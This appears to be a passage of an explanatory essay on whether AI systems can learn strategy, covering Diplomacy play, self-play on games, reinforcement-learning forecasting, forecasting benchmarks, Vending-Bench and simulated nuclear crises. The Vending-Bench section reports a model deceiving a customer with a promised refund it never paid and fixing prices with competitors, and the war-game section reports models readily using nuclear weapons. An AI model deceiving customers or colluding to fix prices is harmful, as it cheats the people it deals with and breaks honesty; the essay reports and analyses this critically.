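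Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which may have helped hide its mistakes.

Cicero was better at judging positions than at communicating. It accounted for how a message might affect the current turn, but not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games but concludes that it hasn't mastered communication and persuasion. The difference may come from its training, since reinforcement learning improved its judgment of positions while its messages came from imitation. Practising that judgment took little compute, but Meta thought simulating whole conversations during self-play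 would take too much.

Later language models can play without this machinery. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) gave ordinary models a text description of the board and let them negotiate and move. Even a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a game, and larger models played best. None of them had special training for the test, so this is some evidence that general ability improves strategy.

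### Does practice at games transfer?

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer in the other direction, from games to reasoning. It trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. One model played both sides and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

One side of a game may have a better chance of winning, so the training program kept a separate average result for each side of each game and subtracted it from that side's reward. If the first player at noughts and crosses averages +0.3 and the second −0.3, a win, which is worth 1, gives the first player an advantage of 0.7 and the second 1.3. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only their moves.

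The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The imitating models learned from 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
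| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation every time. But it added 8 points or more only to base models, and 2 points or less to the two models that already had further training, so it may mostly have drawn out reasoning that ordinary training would have too. An accurate reward mattered, since practice against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse.

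The results on strategy are less impressive. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smallest model's average win rate over six games rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. But the ordinary instruction-following version of the same Qwen model won 57.6% without any self-play, and it did better at the trading game (46.2% to 33.2%). Before training, the base model won less often at noughts and crosses than a program that moved at random, so part of its improvement may have come just from learning to make legal moves.

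Newer models can also learn a game while playing it. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. If models can learn strategy in the same way, slow feedback will be less of an obstacle than Dwarkesh Patel's argument about grindable tasks implies.

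### Forecasting as a trainable part of strategy

A strategist has to predict how rivals, customers or voters will react. Developers can train a model to do this by asking it about past events and showing it only news from before they happened.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model. The questions came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and the researchers later added 100,000 artificial ones. The reward was the negative of the Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the scores were as follows (lower is better):

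| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 |

Training made a small model more accurate than a leading one, but the market remained far ahead.

Standard GRPO worked badly here because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model makes two attempts, forecasting 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.19. On average the 90% forecast scores better, since 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. But dividing by the standard deviation turns both gaps into the same advantage, +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse. The 100% forecast scores better nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards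 false certainty. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were within 10 points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without the division.

Questions are also in shorter supply than games. A chess program can generate another million games overnight, but new questions depend on important events, which accumulate slowly. The researchers showed the model each question only once, because repeated exposure let it memorise the outcomes.

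Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, generated 5,120 training questions from news articles. A separate language model with access to later articles labelled the outcomes. Qwen3-32B's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179 after training. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large, scored 0.211 without this training.

The untrained 32-billion-parameter model had barely done better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Much of its problem was calibration. Its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 22 points on average before training and 10 points afterwards. If the errors were similar at every level of confidence, calibration contributed about 0.22² ≈ 0.05 to the Brier score at first and 0.01 later, so better calibration explains roughly half of the gain. The rest would have come from telling likely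 events from unlikely ones, which is more useful to a strategist. (Most of the researchers on both papers work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training data.)

Training now also covers searching for evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that a model given a fixed set of articles never learns to search, and trains agents on questions about events that haven't happened yet. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) rewards an agent that does its own searching, and uses only questions with a market price between 10% and 90% so that the agent can't score well by predicting the obvious.

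### Have models caught up with expert forecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The superforecasters had last made predictions for it in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

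Many ForecastBench questions also come with a market price. In the pseudonymous forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price after correcting for the 527 forecasters tested. A program that repeated the price would therefore do very well without predicting anything.

Metaculus provides a fairer comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of the ten best bots against a team of professionals, where 0 means equal and a negative number means the professionals won:

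| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

Forecasting has improved a great deal since mid-2025, despite its slow and noisy feedback. It's unclear how much of this improvement came from rewarding accurate forecasts in training. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July, searched for recent information and combined forecasts from several models, so better general models and better search could explain much of the gain. The gain is also hard to compare with progress in mathematics, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be, while a proof can be completely correct.

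### Simulated businesses and simulated wars

Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its final balance is the score. In the original February 2025 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But even the best models sometimes failed completely, for example after misreading a delivery date.

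A harder version covers a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000 in February 2026. The models had improved quickly but were still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy would earn.

The balance also rewards conduct that would be costly in a real business. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised a customer a refund and never sent it. In a version with several sellers, it also fixed prices with competitors. Simulated customers can't sue or warn others unless the designers build that in. Training a model on this score could therefore make it worse at running a real shop, even as it gets better at the simulation.

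War games have a similar weakness and also lack an agreed score. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published results from 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in those with a deadline.

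In these games, models can make threats, anticipate an opponent and change course as a deadline approaches. But it's unknown whether the same choices would work against real governments, because there is no real crisis to check them against. The models also played only against other models, and DORA's results suggest that a strategy that succeeds among similar programs may fail among people. A model that treats the scenario as a game may also use nuclear weapons more readily than it would recommend them to a real leader.

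### Planning and judgment about goals

Real decisions rarely give enough feedback to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a good strategist's major decisions succeed 60% of the time and an average one's succeed 50% of the time. An observer would need about 190 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four major decisions a year, that would take nearly 50 years, and conditions would change long before then.

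One reason to expect planning to improve faster than judgment about goals is that Diplomacy, forecasting questions and Vending-Bench all give a model its objective and score how well it pursues it. They don't measure whether the objective was worth pursuing or when to give it up. In Vending-Bench, a shopkeeper with good judgment might accept a smaller balance to keep customers' trust, and would score lower for it. The best models were at most near the minimum standard on METR's judgment tasks, which also suggests that judgment is behind.

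The opposing argument is that greater general ability improves strategy as well as mathematics and programming. Larger models played Diplomacy better without practising it, and models learned to forecast at a roughly professional level although feedback on forecasts is slow. People have also written a great deal about choosing goals, in histories, memoirs and works of ethics, so models have plenty to imitate. A model that predicts a goal's consequences more accurately should also be better at rejecting bad goals.

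That last step works only if the model's errors about goals come from poor predictions. Better forecasting would help a company see that a price war will ruin it, but wouldn't settle how much profit to give up to keep its staff, because that depends on what the owners value. The evidence for general ability also comes almost entirely from tasks with a fixed objective, so it supports faster planning more than better judgment. A direct test would give successive models the same historical decisions, with names and details disguised, and ask experts to rate the models' choice of goals separately from their plans for reaching them.
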